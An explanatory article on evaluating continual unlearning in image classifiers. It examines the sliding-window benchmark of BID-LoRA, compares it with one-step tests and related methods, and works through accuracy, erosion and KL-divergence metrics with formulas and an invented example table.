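# Sliding-window evaluation of continual unlearning: what repeated forget-and-learn steps show that one-step tests miss

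## What is continual unlearning, and what does a one-step test check?

Continual unlearning is the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained machine-learning model over a series of requests, each applied to the model produced by the previous one. For example, a company might use face recognition at its office entrance, with some people leaving and others joining every few weeks. The system should stop recognising the leavers, start recognising the joiners and keep recognising everyone else. *Learning with Selective Forgetting* (2021), an early paper on the problem, used a version of this example in which staff had moved to other departments. *BID-LoRA* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example again and stresses the legal side: faces are sensitive data, attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model, and European and Californian privacy law both protect people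 against such misuse.

The company could train a new model from scratch after every departure. This would solve the problem, but retraining a large model is expensive and requires keeping everyone's photographs indefinitely, which privacy law may not allow. Researchers study unlearning to get close to the result of retraining without the expense.

### Classes, deletion and the retrained model

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several categories, called classes. In the office system, each employee is a class, and accuracy is the share of test photographs that the system labels correctly. Each update of the model is called a step, and it divides the classes into forget classes (employees who leave), retain classes (employees who stay) and new classes (employees who join).

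Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data or classes from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The standard of success is nonetheless a retrained model. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, give the strict version. Call the training algorithm $A$, the full training data $D$, the data to delete $D_f$ and the remainder $D_r$. Training involves chance (random starting weights, for example), so $A(D_r)$ is a probability distribution over models. An unlearning algorithm $R$ starts from the model already trained on everything, and it achieves exact unlearning if

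$$R(D, A(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D_r),$$

that is, if the two distributions are the same. Somebody who inspected every weight could then find no sign that the deleted data had ever been there. The definition doesn't guarantee a useful model, though. As Liu and colleagues point out, a training algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model passes trivially, so accuracy on the remaining data has to be part of the goal.

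Exact unlearning generally requires retraining at least part of the model, as *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (2025) notes. One way to limit the cost is to split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the model whose shard contained the deleted data. Approximate unlearning relaxes the target instead. In the version that Liu and colleagues quote, for every set $E$ of possible weights,

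$$P\big(R(D, A(D), D_f) \in E\big) \le \delta^{-1}\, P\big(A(D_r) \in E\big).$$

With $\delta = 1$ this is exact unlearning, and smaller values allow larger differences from retraining. The bound is one-sided, so unlearning must not produce any kind of model much more often than retraining would, but it may fail to produce some models that retraining could. For deep networks, researchers often use a looser goal. *A Unified Framework for Continual Learning and Machine Unlearning* (Chatterjee, Chundawat and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the model's outputs have approximately the same distribution as those of a retrained model.

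### Adding knowledge without losing the old

Enrolling the joiners is a separate problem, studied in continual learning, where a model learns a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier ones. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new faces changes the same weights that encode the old faces, and the loss on the new data doesn't penalise the resulting mistakes on the old ones.

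Liu and colleagues give two reasons why catastrophic forgetting may not be enough to make a model forget the people who leave. The user may want the deletion immediately, and afterwards it should be impossible to recover anything about the deleted task or to detect that the model had once learned it. Catastrophic forgetting also degrades the model's performance on the people who stay, not only on those who leave.

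A common defence is a replay buffer, a relatively small store of past training examples that the model trains on again at later steps. The method of Rachapudi and colleagues, for example, assumes a buffer with more than 10% of the data for the retain classes. When a deletion request arrives, the examples of the forget classes must be removed from the buffer too.

A larger buffer helps a model retain what it has learned but slows deletion. Chatterjee and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. Their model learned four tasks, deleted the second and fourth, then learned the fifth. With a buffer of 200 images, learning the fifth task cut accuracy on the first class from 75.6% to 19.6%. With 5,120 images, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 84.8%. But right after the request to delete the second task, the model with the larger buffer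 still scored 23.6% and 8.7% on that task's two classes, compared with 0.0% and 0.1% with the smaller buffer.

Results also depend on what information the model gets during the test. Suppose the office enrols 100 people in batches of ten. In a class-incremental test, the model has one shared set of outputs and must pick the right person out of everyone enrolled so far, so once all 100 are enrolled, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. In a task-incremental test, the model also gets the batch number for each photograph and only has to choose among ten people, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. The second test is easier, and a model that has lost all trace of a batch should still score about 10% on it.

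Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning*, use the class-incremental form. *Learning with Selective Forgetting* uses the task-incremental form, with a separate set of outputs for each task. *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* also classes the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Chatterjee and colleagues as task-incremental. The label seems to fit Chatterjee and colleagues' method only loosely, because their model scores 0.0% on both classes of a deleted two-class task. A model that could only choose between those two outputs would get about half the images right by guessing.

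### The usual one-step test

*An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith, 2025) observes that most unlearning algorithms assume a model is trained once, on one large dataset, and then deployed. The usual test makes the same assumption. The experimenter trains a model on all the data, applies the unlearning method once, and measures forget accuracy and retain accuracy. The experimenter then compares both with the accuracies of a reference model, often called an oracle, that was trained from scratch without the deleted data. A good method comes close to the reference on both measures and takes far less computation than retraining. Some papers add a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from the model's outputs whether a given example was in the training data.

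Raw accuracies are hard to interpret without the retrained reference. Chatterjee and colleagues report 19.6% accuracy on the first class with the small buffer, but their retrained baseline reaches only 44.6% on that class at the same buffer size. The 25-point gap is still large, but much of the roughly 80-point shortfall from a perfect score would also have occurred with retraining.

### Knowledge Swapping: one step of forgetting, retaining and learning

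A one-step test can check learning as well as forgetting. *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning* (Xing, Cheng and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) defines a task with one set of classes to forget, one to retain and one to learn. Its image classifier is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. In the main experiment, the classifier has to forget five of those classes, keep the other 95 and learn five from a different dataset. The new classes are bird species, satellite scenes, pet breeds or plant diseases, depending on the run.

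The method freezes the original weights and trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), pairs of small matrices whose product adds a correction to a larger weight matrix. Learning minimises the error on the retain and new classes. Forgetting raises the error on the forget classes while keeping it low on the rest. Because an error can grow without limit and destabilise training, the forgetting term is $\mathrm{ReLU}(B - \mathcal{L}_f)$, where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the error on the forget classes and $B$ is a fixed bound. Once the error reaches $B$, the term is zero and stops raising the error. A further penalty keeps the adapters small.

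The experiment's main variable is the order of the two phases. The accuracies with birds as the new classes, in percent, were:

| Stage | Retain | New | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.08 | 0 | 84.4 |
| Learn only | 86.67 | 94.04 | 82.44 |
| Learn, then forget | 86.4 | 91.66 | 0 |
| Forget only | 86.63 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Forget, then learn | 86.94 | 94.04 | 80.8 |

Learning first and forgetting second works as intended. The model learns the birds, forgets the five unwanted classes completely, and loses 1.68 points of accuracy on the rest. With ten classes to forget and ten to learn, the loss on the retain classes is 3.07 points. The reverse order fails. Forgetting cuts accuracy on the unwanted classes to 0.4%, but learning the birds then raises it to 80.8%, almost where it started, even though the learning phase used no images of those classes.

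Xing and colleagues attribute this to where in the network the changes happen. Forgetting mostly altered the later layers, which handle high-level categories, while learning mostly altered the early layers, which handle simple visual features. Learning after forgetting therefore changes the inputs to the layers that did the forgetting, and the suppression stops working. Their measurements of weight changes fit this explanation, but the penalty on adapter size may also contribute. If both phases share the same adapters, shrinking them moves the model back towards its original weights, with which it could recognise the forget classes. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

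The size of the rebound also depends on the task. In object detection, mean average precision on the unwanted classes fell from 44.5 to 3.4 after forgetting, and later learning with birds raised it only to 7.7 and with dogs to 11.1. In semantic segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, the rebound was large again.

One sequence in the segmentation experiments goes beyond a single step: the model learns, forgets, then learns again. With new classes from the Pascal VOC dataset, the overlap score on the forget classes started at 68.31, fell to 0.12 after forgetting, and rose to 45.51 after the second round of learning. So the recommended order does well partly because forgetting comes last and the score is measured immediately, whereas in the office another group of people always joins afterwards.

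Xing and colleagues compare their results only with the starting model. They give no figures for a model retrained without the forget classes, so it is hard to say how much of the 1.68-point loss a better method could have avoided.

### What one step leaves open

A one-step test can't show whether that 1.68-point drop would recur with each update. It might be a one-time effect of adapting a pretrained model, in which case the retain classes would score about the same after the tenth update as after the first. Or each update might lower the score by the same amount, for a total drop of nearly 17 points after ten.

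A single measurement right after deletion also can't show whether the forget classes stay forgotten through later updates, whether deleting a second group disturbs classes that nobody asked to remove, or whether new classes get harder to learn as updates accumulate. In Knowledge Swapping, every forget class comes from the original pretraining. An office system will eventually have to delete someone it enrolled in an earlier update, and the network may represent that person's class differently from one it learned in pretraining. Finally, the method that performs best after one step may no longer be the best after many updates.

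### How learning and unlearning came together

Work on the combined setting, continual learning-unlearning (CLU), began with *Learning with Selective Forgetting* in 2021. Its method blends a random colour pattern, a "mnemonic code", into the training images of each class, and later forgets a class by leaving its code out of further training. In 2022 Liu and colleagues introduced CLPU-DER++, which learns each task that might need to be deleted in a separate temporary network and deletes that network on request. UniCLUN, from Chatterjee and colleagues in 2024, trains a student network to imitate a teacher that holds the old knowledge and, on the data to delete, a randomly initialised "bad teacher". In 2025 Huang and colleagues introduced UG-CLU, which combines learning, deletion and retention in one gradient update and corrects the update's direction to protect the retained data. It can delete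 single classes or examples as well as whole tasks. UnCLe, from Adhikari and colleagues in the same year, uses a hypernetwork, which generates another network's weights for each task, and deletes a task by training the hypernetwork to output random noise for it.

Rachapudi and colleagues object that researchers had tried all these methods only in "limited scenarios involving a few additions and deletions". The objection is fair to CLPU-DER++, whose benchmark has eight requests, two of them deletions, and to UniCLUN, whose longest sequences contain three deletions. It is less fair to UnCLe, since Adhikari and colleagues used random sequences of learning and unlearning over 20 tasks. Rachapudi and colleagues instead propose a sliding-window test, which replaces ten classes at every step.

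## How does a sliding-window test work?

A sliding-window test puts the classes in a fixed order and requires the model to know only one consecutive group of them at a time, called the window. At each step, the window moves forward by a fixed number of classes, called the stride. The classes leaving the window are the forget classes, those entering it are the new classes, and those staying in it are the retain classes.

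Rachapudi and colleagues use a window of 30 classes and a stride of ten. The model initially recognizes classes 0–29. Each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and after six steps the model should recognize only classes 60–89.

| Step | Forget | Retain | Learn | Window afterwards | Starting classes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0–29 | 30 |
| 1 | 0–9 | 10–29 | 30–39 | 10–39 | 20 |
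| 2 | 10–19 | 20–39 | 40–49 | 20–49 | 10 |
| 3 | 20–29 | 30–49 | 50–59 | 30–59 | 0 |
| 4 | 30–39 | 40–59 | 60–69 | 40–69 | 0 |
| 5 | 40–49 | 50–69 | 70–79 | 50–79 | 0 |
| 6 | 50–59 | 60–79 | 80–89 | 60–89 | 0 |

The first three steps delete classes that the model knew from the start. The last three delete classes that it learned during the test, which Knowledge Swapping never required. Although BID-LoRA alternates between retaining, learning and forgetting within every training batch, so that no step ends with a separate learning or forgetting phase, every step from step 2 onwards still teaches the model new classes after earlier steps have deleted others. In Knowledge Swapping, learning after forgetting brought deleted classes back.

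### Data, starting models and replay buffer

Rachapudi and colleagues run the test on two datasets. One, CIFAR-100, contains small photographs in 100 classes, whose standard numbering is alphabetical. If the experiment keeps that numbering, step 1 deletes the classes from "apple" to "bottle" and adds those from "dolphin" to "keyboard". At step 2, the model has to forget "boy" while still recognising "girl", which it learned one step earlier. The model is a data-efficient image transformer (DeiT), a vision transformer designed to need relatively little training data.

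The other dataset, CASIA-Face100, contains photographs of 100 people. In *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2024) selected these people from the larger CASIA-WebFace collection and trained a Face Transformer, a face recognition model, on all 100. In their own test, the model forgets 20 people at each of four steps, in a random order, and learns nobody new.

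Rachapudi and colleagues use the same faces and the same type of model, but they start from a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) for classes 0–29, because a model already trained on all 100 people couldn't be used to test whether it can learn someone new. The number of classes stays at 30 throughout, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' test it shrinks from 100 to 20. A constant number makes accuracies easier to compare across steps, because the model always has the same number of classes to tell apart.

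At each step the model has the data for the ten forget classes and the ten new classes, but only 10% of the data for the 20 retain classes, held in a replay buffer. CIFAR-100 normally has 500 training images per class, so the buffer would hold about 50 per class. In a separate experiment on buffer size, Rachapudi and colleagues found that cutting the retain data from 100% to 10% made training ten times faster and lowered accuracy on the retain and new classes together from 72.58% to 69.98%.

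### The oracle and the three conditions for success

Rachapudi and colleagues train an oracle for each window directly on that window's 30 classes. Huang and colleagues define their oracle more generally, as the best model for everything learned so far minus everything deleted so far. The two definitions agree in a sliding-window test because the remaining classes are exactly those in the window.

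The choice of reference affects what a comparison can show. Zhao and colleagues also compare their method with retraining, but they give the retrained model only the replay data and the same number of training epochs (passes through the data) as the other methods. After the first step, the retrained model recognised only 10.5% of the photographs of people it should have known, compared with 72.1% for their own method. They attribute this to severe underfitting, meaning too little training. Such a model shows how retraining performs with limited data and training, but it can't serve as an upper limit on accuracy, which is the purpose of the oracle.

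The windows also differ in difficulty. On CIFAR-100 the oracle's overall accuracy ranges from 75.60% at step 2 to 79.16% at step 6, and on the faces from 94.58% to 96.87%. A method's accuracy can therefore fall by a point or two between steps because the new window is harder.

Rachapudi and colleagues define success formally. Let $\mathcal{M}^{(t)}$ be the model after step $t$, and let $D_f^{(t)}$, $D_r^{(t)}$ and $D_{\text{new}}^{(t)}$ be the data for that step's forget, retain and new classes. The three conditions are

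$$\mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathcal{M}^{(t)}, D_f^{(i)}\big) \le \frac{1}{C} \quad \text{for all } i \le t,$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathcal{M}^{(t)}, D_r^{(t)}\big) \approx \mathrm{Acc}\big(\text{Oracle}, D_r^{(t)}\big),$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathcal{M}^{(t)}, D_{\text{new}}^{(t)}\big) \approx \mathrm{Acc}\big(\text{Oracle}, D_{\text{new}}^{(t)}\big).$$

So the model should do no better than guessing on anything it has ever had to forget, and about as well as the oracle on the retain and new classes.

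The threshold $1/C$ is ambiguous because Rachapudi and colleagues define $C$ only as "the number of classes". This could mean the 30 classes in the window, which gives a threshold of 3.3%, or the 100 classes in the dataset, which gives 1%. At step 1 on CIFAR-100, UniCLUN has a forget accuracy of 2.37%, so it passes only if $C$ is 30. BID-LoRA passes either way because it stays below 1% at every step.

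The forgetting condition applies "for all $i \le t$", so it becomes stricter at each step and covers six groups of ten classes by step 6. The results tables, however, give a single forget accuracy per step, which probably covers only the latest group. On CIFAR-100, BID-LoRA's six forget accuracies and six new-class accuracies are all multiples of 1/750 after rounding, as expected if each figure came from ten classes and the same number of test images. If the forget accuracy covered all earlier groups, the number of images would grow at every step, and the figures would probably not fit this pattern.

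Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on the earlier groups separately, which can reveal changes that the latest group's accuracy alone would not show. In their comparison, a variant of an unlearning algorithm called SCRUB cut accuracy on the first group of 20 people to 1.7%. After the second step, accuracy on the second group was 3.0%, but accuracy on the first group had risen to 9.0%.

The other two conditions are also hard to check against the published results. They use "≈" without stating a tolerance, and the tables give only the oracle's overall accuracy on all 30 classes. A reader therefore can't tell whether a gap between a method and the oracle comes from the retain classes or the new ones.

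### The arithmetic of turnover

Three numbers describe a sliding-window test: the window size $W$, the stride $s$ and the number of steps $T$. After $k$ steps the window covers classes $ks$ to $ks + W - 1$. Each step replaces $s$ of the $W$ classes, so turnover per step is

$$\frac{s}{W}.$$

Because the oldest classes always leave first, each step removes $s$ of the starting classes until none are left. The share of the starting window that remains after $k$ steps is

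$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{ks}{W}\right).$$

It reaches zero after $W/s$ steps (rounded up), which is one full turnover. A test with $T$ steps uses $W + Ts$ classes, because the model starts with $W$ and learns $s$ more at each step.

With $W = 30$, $s = 10$ and $T = 6$, each step replaces one third of the window, so a full turnover takes three steps. The test therefore contains two full turnovers and uses 90 classes. Both datasets have 100 classes, so the test could have run one more step.

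The size of the dataset limits how far such a test can go. With $N$ classes there can be at most $(N - W)/s$ steps. Each step contributes $s/W$ of a turnover, so the maximum number of full turnovers is

$$\frac{N - W}{s} \cdot \frac{s}{W} = \frac{N - W}{W}.$$

Changing the stride cannot raise the maximum number of turnovers, which is about 2.3 with 100 classes and a window of 30. A stride of one would allow 70 steps instead of seven, but the model would still replace its knowledge only about 2.3 times, and the experimenter would have to train 70 oracles.

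More turnovers require a larger dataset or a smaller window. TinyImageNet, the 200-class dataset that Adhikari and colleagues use, would allow 17 steps of ten classes with the same window, which is 5.7 turnovers. Shrinking the window to ten classes would allow nine turnovers on CIFAR-100, but telling ten classes apart is much easier than telling 30 apart.

### Why Rachapudi and colleagues chose this design

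One of the three reasons Rachapudi and colleagues give for the sliding window is that it tests longevity. The protocol has more deletions than the CLPU-DER++ and UniCLUN tests. It also deletes and learns at every step, so a method that damages the model slightly each time can do so six times. These are reasonable grounds for using the protocol to test repeated updating, but it is a weaker test of long-term memory because the model doesn't have to remember any class for long.

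All 30 starting classes are gone after step 3. They also argue that the test replaces every piece of the model's starting knowledge, but the network may keep some of what it learned from those classes. A network trained to recognise chairs and clocks learns to detect edges, textures and shapes, and can use the same features for lamps. A good method would probably keep most of these features while replacing all the classes.

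Based on this second argument, Rachapudi and colleagues call their protocol the first benchmark for complete knowledge replacement over multiple cycles. Of the continual learning-unlearning tests discussed so far, it seems to be the only one that guarantees complete replacement by design.

The remaining reason is that good performance over many transitions is harder to cherry-pick than one favourable example. Once an experimenter has fixed the class order, window size and stride, they can't choose an easy class to delete at step 4, because those settings determine the rest of the sequence. But the experimenter still chooses the settings, and the published test uses one window size, one stride and one order. By comparison, Huang and colleagues tried two request sequences when deleting individual classes, and averaged five trials of each. Running the sliding window over several random class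 orders would show how much the results depend on the order that Rachapudi and colleagues used.

### What the window leaves out

The most important limit is that the test measures retention for only a short time. A class that enters at step $k$ leaves at step $k + W/s$, so it counts as a retain class for only the $W/s - 1$ steps in between, which is two steps in this test. Classes 30–39, for example, enter at step 1, stay through steps 2 and 3, and leave at step 4. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the model could still recognise a class five steps after learning it.

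The test provides even less evidence about retention of the starting classes. The model forgets classes 0–9 immediately, keeps classes 10–19 for one step and keeps classes 20–29 for two. After step 3, no starting classes remain for measuring lasting retention. This is a problem because Rachapudi and colleagues want to measure knowledge leakage, which they describe as the gradual loss of a model's foundational knowledge over repeated cycles. By step 6, the retain classes are 60–79, all of which the model learned at steps 4 and 5. A drop in retain accuracy between steps 1 and 6 could therefore come from accumulated damage to the network, but not from the gradual loss of any particular class over six steps.

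A smaller stride would help measure gradual loss. With a stride of one, each class would stay in the window for 29 steps after the model learned it. The test could also include some classes that never leave the window, and their accuracy after each step would measure gradual loss directly.

The sliding window also fixes the order of deletion. In a real office, a new employee may leave before the founder does, but the sliding window never requires a model to delete a recent class while keeping an older one. One sequence that Huang and colleagues run on CIFAR-10 does require this: (+0,1), (+2,3), (−0,1), (+4,5), (+6,7), (−4,5), (+8,9), where plus means learn and minus means delete. The model has to delete classes 4 and 5 but keep classes 2 and 3, which it learned earlier, until the end of the sequence.

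If each step instead removed ten of the 30 current classes at random, some starting classes would remain much longer. Each starting class would have a two-thirds chance of being kept at each step, so on average about nine of the 30 would remain after three steps, and between two and three after six.

Removing the oldest classes first may also make forgetting look easier than it is. Models tend to lose old knowledge anyway through catastrophic forgetting, particularly once the examples have left the replay buffer, and this test requires them to forget that same knowledge. Huang and colleagues include a baseline that handles deletion requests by continuing to train on the remaining data. In the sequence above, it reduced average accuracy on the deleted classes to 10.04%. That isn't good enough for deletion, but it gives a sense of how much forgetting happens without any technique aimed at removing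 the classes. The six-step comparison has no such baseline, so it's hard to say how much of each method's forgetting comes from the method itself.

Classes also leave in the same groups they arrived in. The model learns classes 30–39 together at step 1 and deletes them together at step 4. This suits methods such as CLPU-DER++ and UnCLe, which can delete only a whole task at a time. For these methods, the experimenter only has to divide the 30 starting classes into three tasks. If one class from each group left at every step, an experimenter couldn't run these methods in their usual form.

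Finally, no forgotten class ever returns, although in practice a company may rehire someone, or a person may withdraw consent and later give it again. The formal conditions require accuracy on every forgotten class to stay below $1/C$ at all later steps, so a model that successfully relearned a class would fail. The test also has no steps with only deletions or only additions, although Rachapudi and colleagues designed BID-LoRA to handle both.

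### The other sliding window, in data-stream learning

The term "sliding window" is much older than this test, and in research on data streams it refers to a way of keeping a model up to date rather than testing it. A data stream is a sequence of examples that keeps arriving, such as card payments or sensor readings. The patterns in it can change over time, which researchers call concept drift. A common response is to train only on recent examples, which are called the window.

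The length of such a window can vary. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) describes a method that recomputes it from the rate of change in the data, so the user doesn't have to guess how quickly old examples become useless.

Data-stream researchers also use windows to average scores. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) describes the usual evaluation procedure, called test-then-train. The model predicts the label of each new example, then trains on that example. Early predictions are often poor because the model has barely begun to learn, so averaging all the scores understates its current performance. Averaging only the recent scores avoids this.

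That is closer to a test, but the window still contains recent predictions, not a set of classes that the model should know. A class can drop out of the window by chance, even if nobody has asked the model to forget it. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) show this with eight examples from classes A, B and C. The last four contain no C, so with a window of four, the share of C examples that the model gets right is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

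The two meanings are closest in *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues, March 2026), which appeared a month before the BID-LoRA paper. The standard method keeps the last $L$ chunks of data and retrains the model from scratch whenever a new chunk arrives. Woźniak and colleagues instead unlearn the oldest chunk and then train on the newest. In their experiments, this took about 2 seconds per chunk, compared with more than 6 for retraining.

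This looks very much like the sliding window of Rachapudi and colleagues, but its purpose is different. Woźniak and colleagues want good predictions on current data and say they don't study guarantees of removal. Their method still succeeds if harmless traces of an old chunk remain in the model, though those traces would be a failure in a test of deletion.

Their mathematical analysis is still relevant to repeated deletion. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights of the updated model after step $t$, and $\theta_t^*$ the weights of a model retrained on the current window. Suppose that each step adds an error of at most $\delta$, partly from imperfect unlearning and partly from forgetting older data while training on the new chunk. Then

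$$\|\theta_t - \theta_t^*\| \le \|\theta_{t-1} - \theta_{t-1}^*\| + \delta.$$

If the two models start out identical, the distance between them after a full turnover of $L$ chunks is at most $L\delta$. For a smooth loss function, where the constant $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss can curve, the updated model's expected loss on new data exceeds the retrained model's by at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}(L\delta)^2.$$

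If $\delta$ stays the same, the bound therefore grows with the square of the number of steps in a turnover. This is a worst case, and actual errors may partly cancel. Woźniak and colleagues find that when the data stop changing, the errors needn't keep growing, because training on each new chunk pulls the weights back towards the same optimum. The error then settles at a level where this pull balances the error that each step adds.

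Their analysis assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single bowl-shaped minimum. The losses of deep networks aren't strongly convex, so neither result applies directly to a model such as BID-LoRA. The case where error accumulates is the closer comparison, because the target changes at every step of a class-based sliding window.

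## How is knowledge turnover measured from step to step?

Woźniak and colleagues measured error as a distance between two sets of weights. Tests on deep networks usually compare behaviour instead, because two networks can have very different weights and still label photographs the same way. The basic record is a table with a row for each class and a column for each step, where $a_{t,c}$ is the accuracy on class $c$ after step $t$. Most published measures are averages of these accuracies or differences between them, and two measures can give opposite impressions of the same table.

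In this invented example, the window holds three classes and the stride is one. The model starts with classes A, B and C, and at each of four steps it should delete its oldest class and learn a new one. Accuracies are in percent, and italics mark those on classes the model should already have forgotten.

| Class | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | *2* | *8* | *15* | *20* |
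| B | 92 | 88 | *30* | *6* | *2* |
| C | 88 | 86 | 82 | *0* | *2* |
| D | – | 90 | 84 | 80 | *0* |
| E | – | – | 92 | 84 | 76 |
| F | – | – | – | 88 | 80 |
| G | – | – | – | – | 90 |

This model has three faults. Class A disappears at step 1 and then gradually comes back. Class B is still at 30% right after its deletion and only falls to 2% later. The classes the model should keep lose a few points at every step.

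### Accuracy inside the window

Rachapudi and colleagues report forget, retain, new and overall accuracy after each step. At step 3 of the example, the forget class is C (0%), the retain classes D and E average 82%, and the new class F is at 88%. Overall accuracy is the average over D, E and F, which is 84%. If every class has the same number of test images, then with window size $W$ and stride $s$,

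$$\mathrm{Acc}_o = \frac{(W-s)\,\mathrm{Acc}_r + s\,\mathrm{Acc}_n}{W}.$$

In the BID-LoRA design, as in the example, overall accuracy is two thirds of retain accuracy plus one third of new accuracy. Readers can use this formula to check published tables. For BID-LoRA at step 2 on CIFAR-100, a retain accuracy of 70.83% and a new accuracy of 79.87% give 73.84%, which matches the reported overall accuracy.

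| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget (latest class) | 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Forget (all deleted classes) | 2 | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Retain | 87 | 83 | 82 | 78 |
| New | 90 | 92 | 88 | 90 |
| Overall | 88 | 86 | 84 | 82 |

Rachapudi and colleagues measure knowledge leakage as the fall in overall accuracy from the first step to the last, which is six points here. This is a slightly odd way to measure the loss of old knowledge, because a third of overall accuracy comes from classes the model has just learned. Retain accuracy falls by nine points over the same steps.

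Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, study models that only delete, and they use retain accuracy alone. Their term for its gradual decline is knowledge erosion. If $R_t$ is retain accuracy after step $t$ and the test has $T$ steps, their score is the average fall per step:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(R_t - R_{t+1}\big) = \frac{R_1 - R_T}{T-1}.$$

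The middle terms cancel, so the score depends only on the first and last steps. The example scores $(87-78)/3 = 3$ points per step, and it would still score 3 if retain accuracy had fallen to 40% at step 2 and then recovered. Both this score and the leakage score start counting after step 1, so they leave out the effect of the first update. This helps separate repeated damage from a one-time loss, but readers still need the starting accuracy to know the total.

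Comparing the model with the oracle at every step largely removes the effect of differences in difficulty between windows. If the oracle scored 90% on every window in the example, the gap would be 2, 4, 6 and then 8 points.

### Learning accuracy and the forgetting measure

Huang and colleagues instead judge the model mainly at the end of the sequence. Their learning accuracy is the final model's average accuracy over the $T$ tasks,

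$$\mathrm{LA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j},$$

where $j$ stands for a task, meaning a group of classes that the model learned together. As written, the sum includes deleted tasks, but the published results can't include them. In one CIFAR-10 sequence, the model has to delete four of the ten classes. The retrained reference scores 0% on those four and still has a learning accuracy of 95.77%, whereas an average over all ten classes could not exceed 60%. So learning accuracy must cover only the classes that should remain. In the example these are E, F and G, and the result is 82%, the same as overall accuracy at step 4.

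Their forgetting measure is about unwanted forgetting. For each remaining task, it takes the drop from the best accuracy at any step to the final accuracy, and then averages the drops:

$$\mathrm{FM} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ \max_{i}\,\big(a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}\big).$$

Class E drops from 92% to 76% and class F from 88% to 80%, so the average drop is 12 points. Class G doesn't count because the model has only just learned it. The formula can't give a negative number, since the final step is one of the steps it compares. But Huang and colleagues print values such as −6.10 and treat higher as better, so they have evidently reversed the sign. This example would appear as −12 in their tables.

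A model that never learned a class well has less accuracy to lose, so a small drop isn't always a good result. Huang and colleagues combined one continual-learning method with several unlearning methods. With L2UL, the model lost only 2.37 points from its best accuracies but finished at 86.43% accuracy, while with SalUn it lost 6.25 points and finished at 90.05%. They therefore recommend comparing the forgetting measure only between methods with similar learning accuracy.

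### Distance from the oracle's predictions

Accuracy only records whether the model's first choice was right. A classifier also assigns a probability to every class, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares these probabilities with the oracle's. If the oracle gives class $k$ probability $p_k$ and the model gives it $q_k$, the divergence for one image is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

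Suppose that for a photograph of class E, the oracle assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to classes E, F and G, and the model assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both predict E, so their accuracy on this photograph is the same, but the divergence between their predictions is 0.12.

Rachapudi and colleagues' target of a divergence approaching zero is probably too strict, because two oracles with different random starting weights don't make identical predictions, as Huang and colleagues point out. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sequence, the retrained reference itself has a divergence of 0.22, compared with 0.71 for UG-CLU and 1.00 for UniCLUN. A method with a divergence of 0.25 would be about as close to the oracle as a second oracle would be. Rachapudi and colleagues don't give this baseline for their own test, so it is hard to judge how far BID-LoRA's 0.67 at step 1 on CIFAR-100 is from the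 best achievable value.

### The latest deletion or every deletion

"Forget accuracy" can mean accuracy on the classes in the latest request or on all the classes deleted so far. At step 4 of the example, accuracy is 0% on the latest request and 6% on all deleted classes. Accuracy on class A has recovered to 20%, which can't be seen from either average.

At step 6 of the BID-LoRA test, the latest request covers only ten of the 60 deleted classes, but the success condition applies to all six groups. Suppose the model regained 18% accuracy on the first group of ten classes and stayed at 0% on the other 50. Accuracy would be 0% on the latest group and would average 3% over all 60 classes, just under $1/30$. Only a separate accuracy figure for the first group would show that the model had failed.

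The forget accuracies that Rachapudi and colleagues report probably cover only the latest group, so they can't be used to check whether BID-LoRA meets its own success condition in steps after the first.

Park and colleagues report accuracy on the most recently deleted classes separately from accuracy on those deleted earlier, and the difference can be large. They deleted three classes from a CIFAR-100 model at each of three steps. SalUn trains on random labels for the forget data and changes only the most relevant weights. After the second step, it had 0.56% accuracy on the latest three classes, which would look nearly perfect if reported alone, but 16.11% on the three from the first step. For NegGrad, which increases the error on the forget data, the figures were 17.11% and 68.78%.

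The imbalance can also go the other way, with earlier deletions holding while the newest is incomplete. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) deleted two TinyImageNet classes at each of four steps and, from the second step on, reported accuracy on the classes from all earlier steps. One of their comparison methods trains the model on random labels for the forget classes and correct labels for the rest. After step 4, the model trained this way still recognised 17.6% of the training images from the latest two classes, but only 1.07% from the earlier six.

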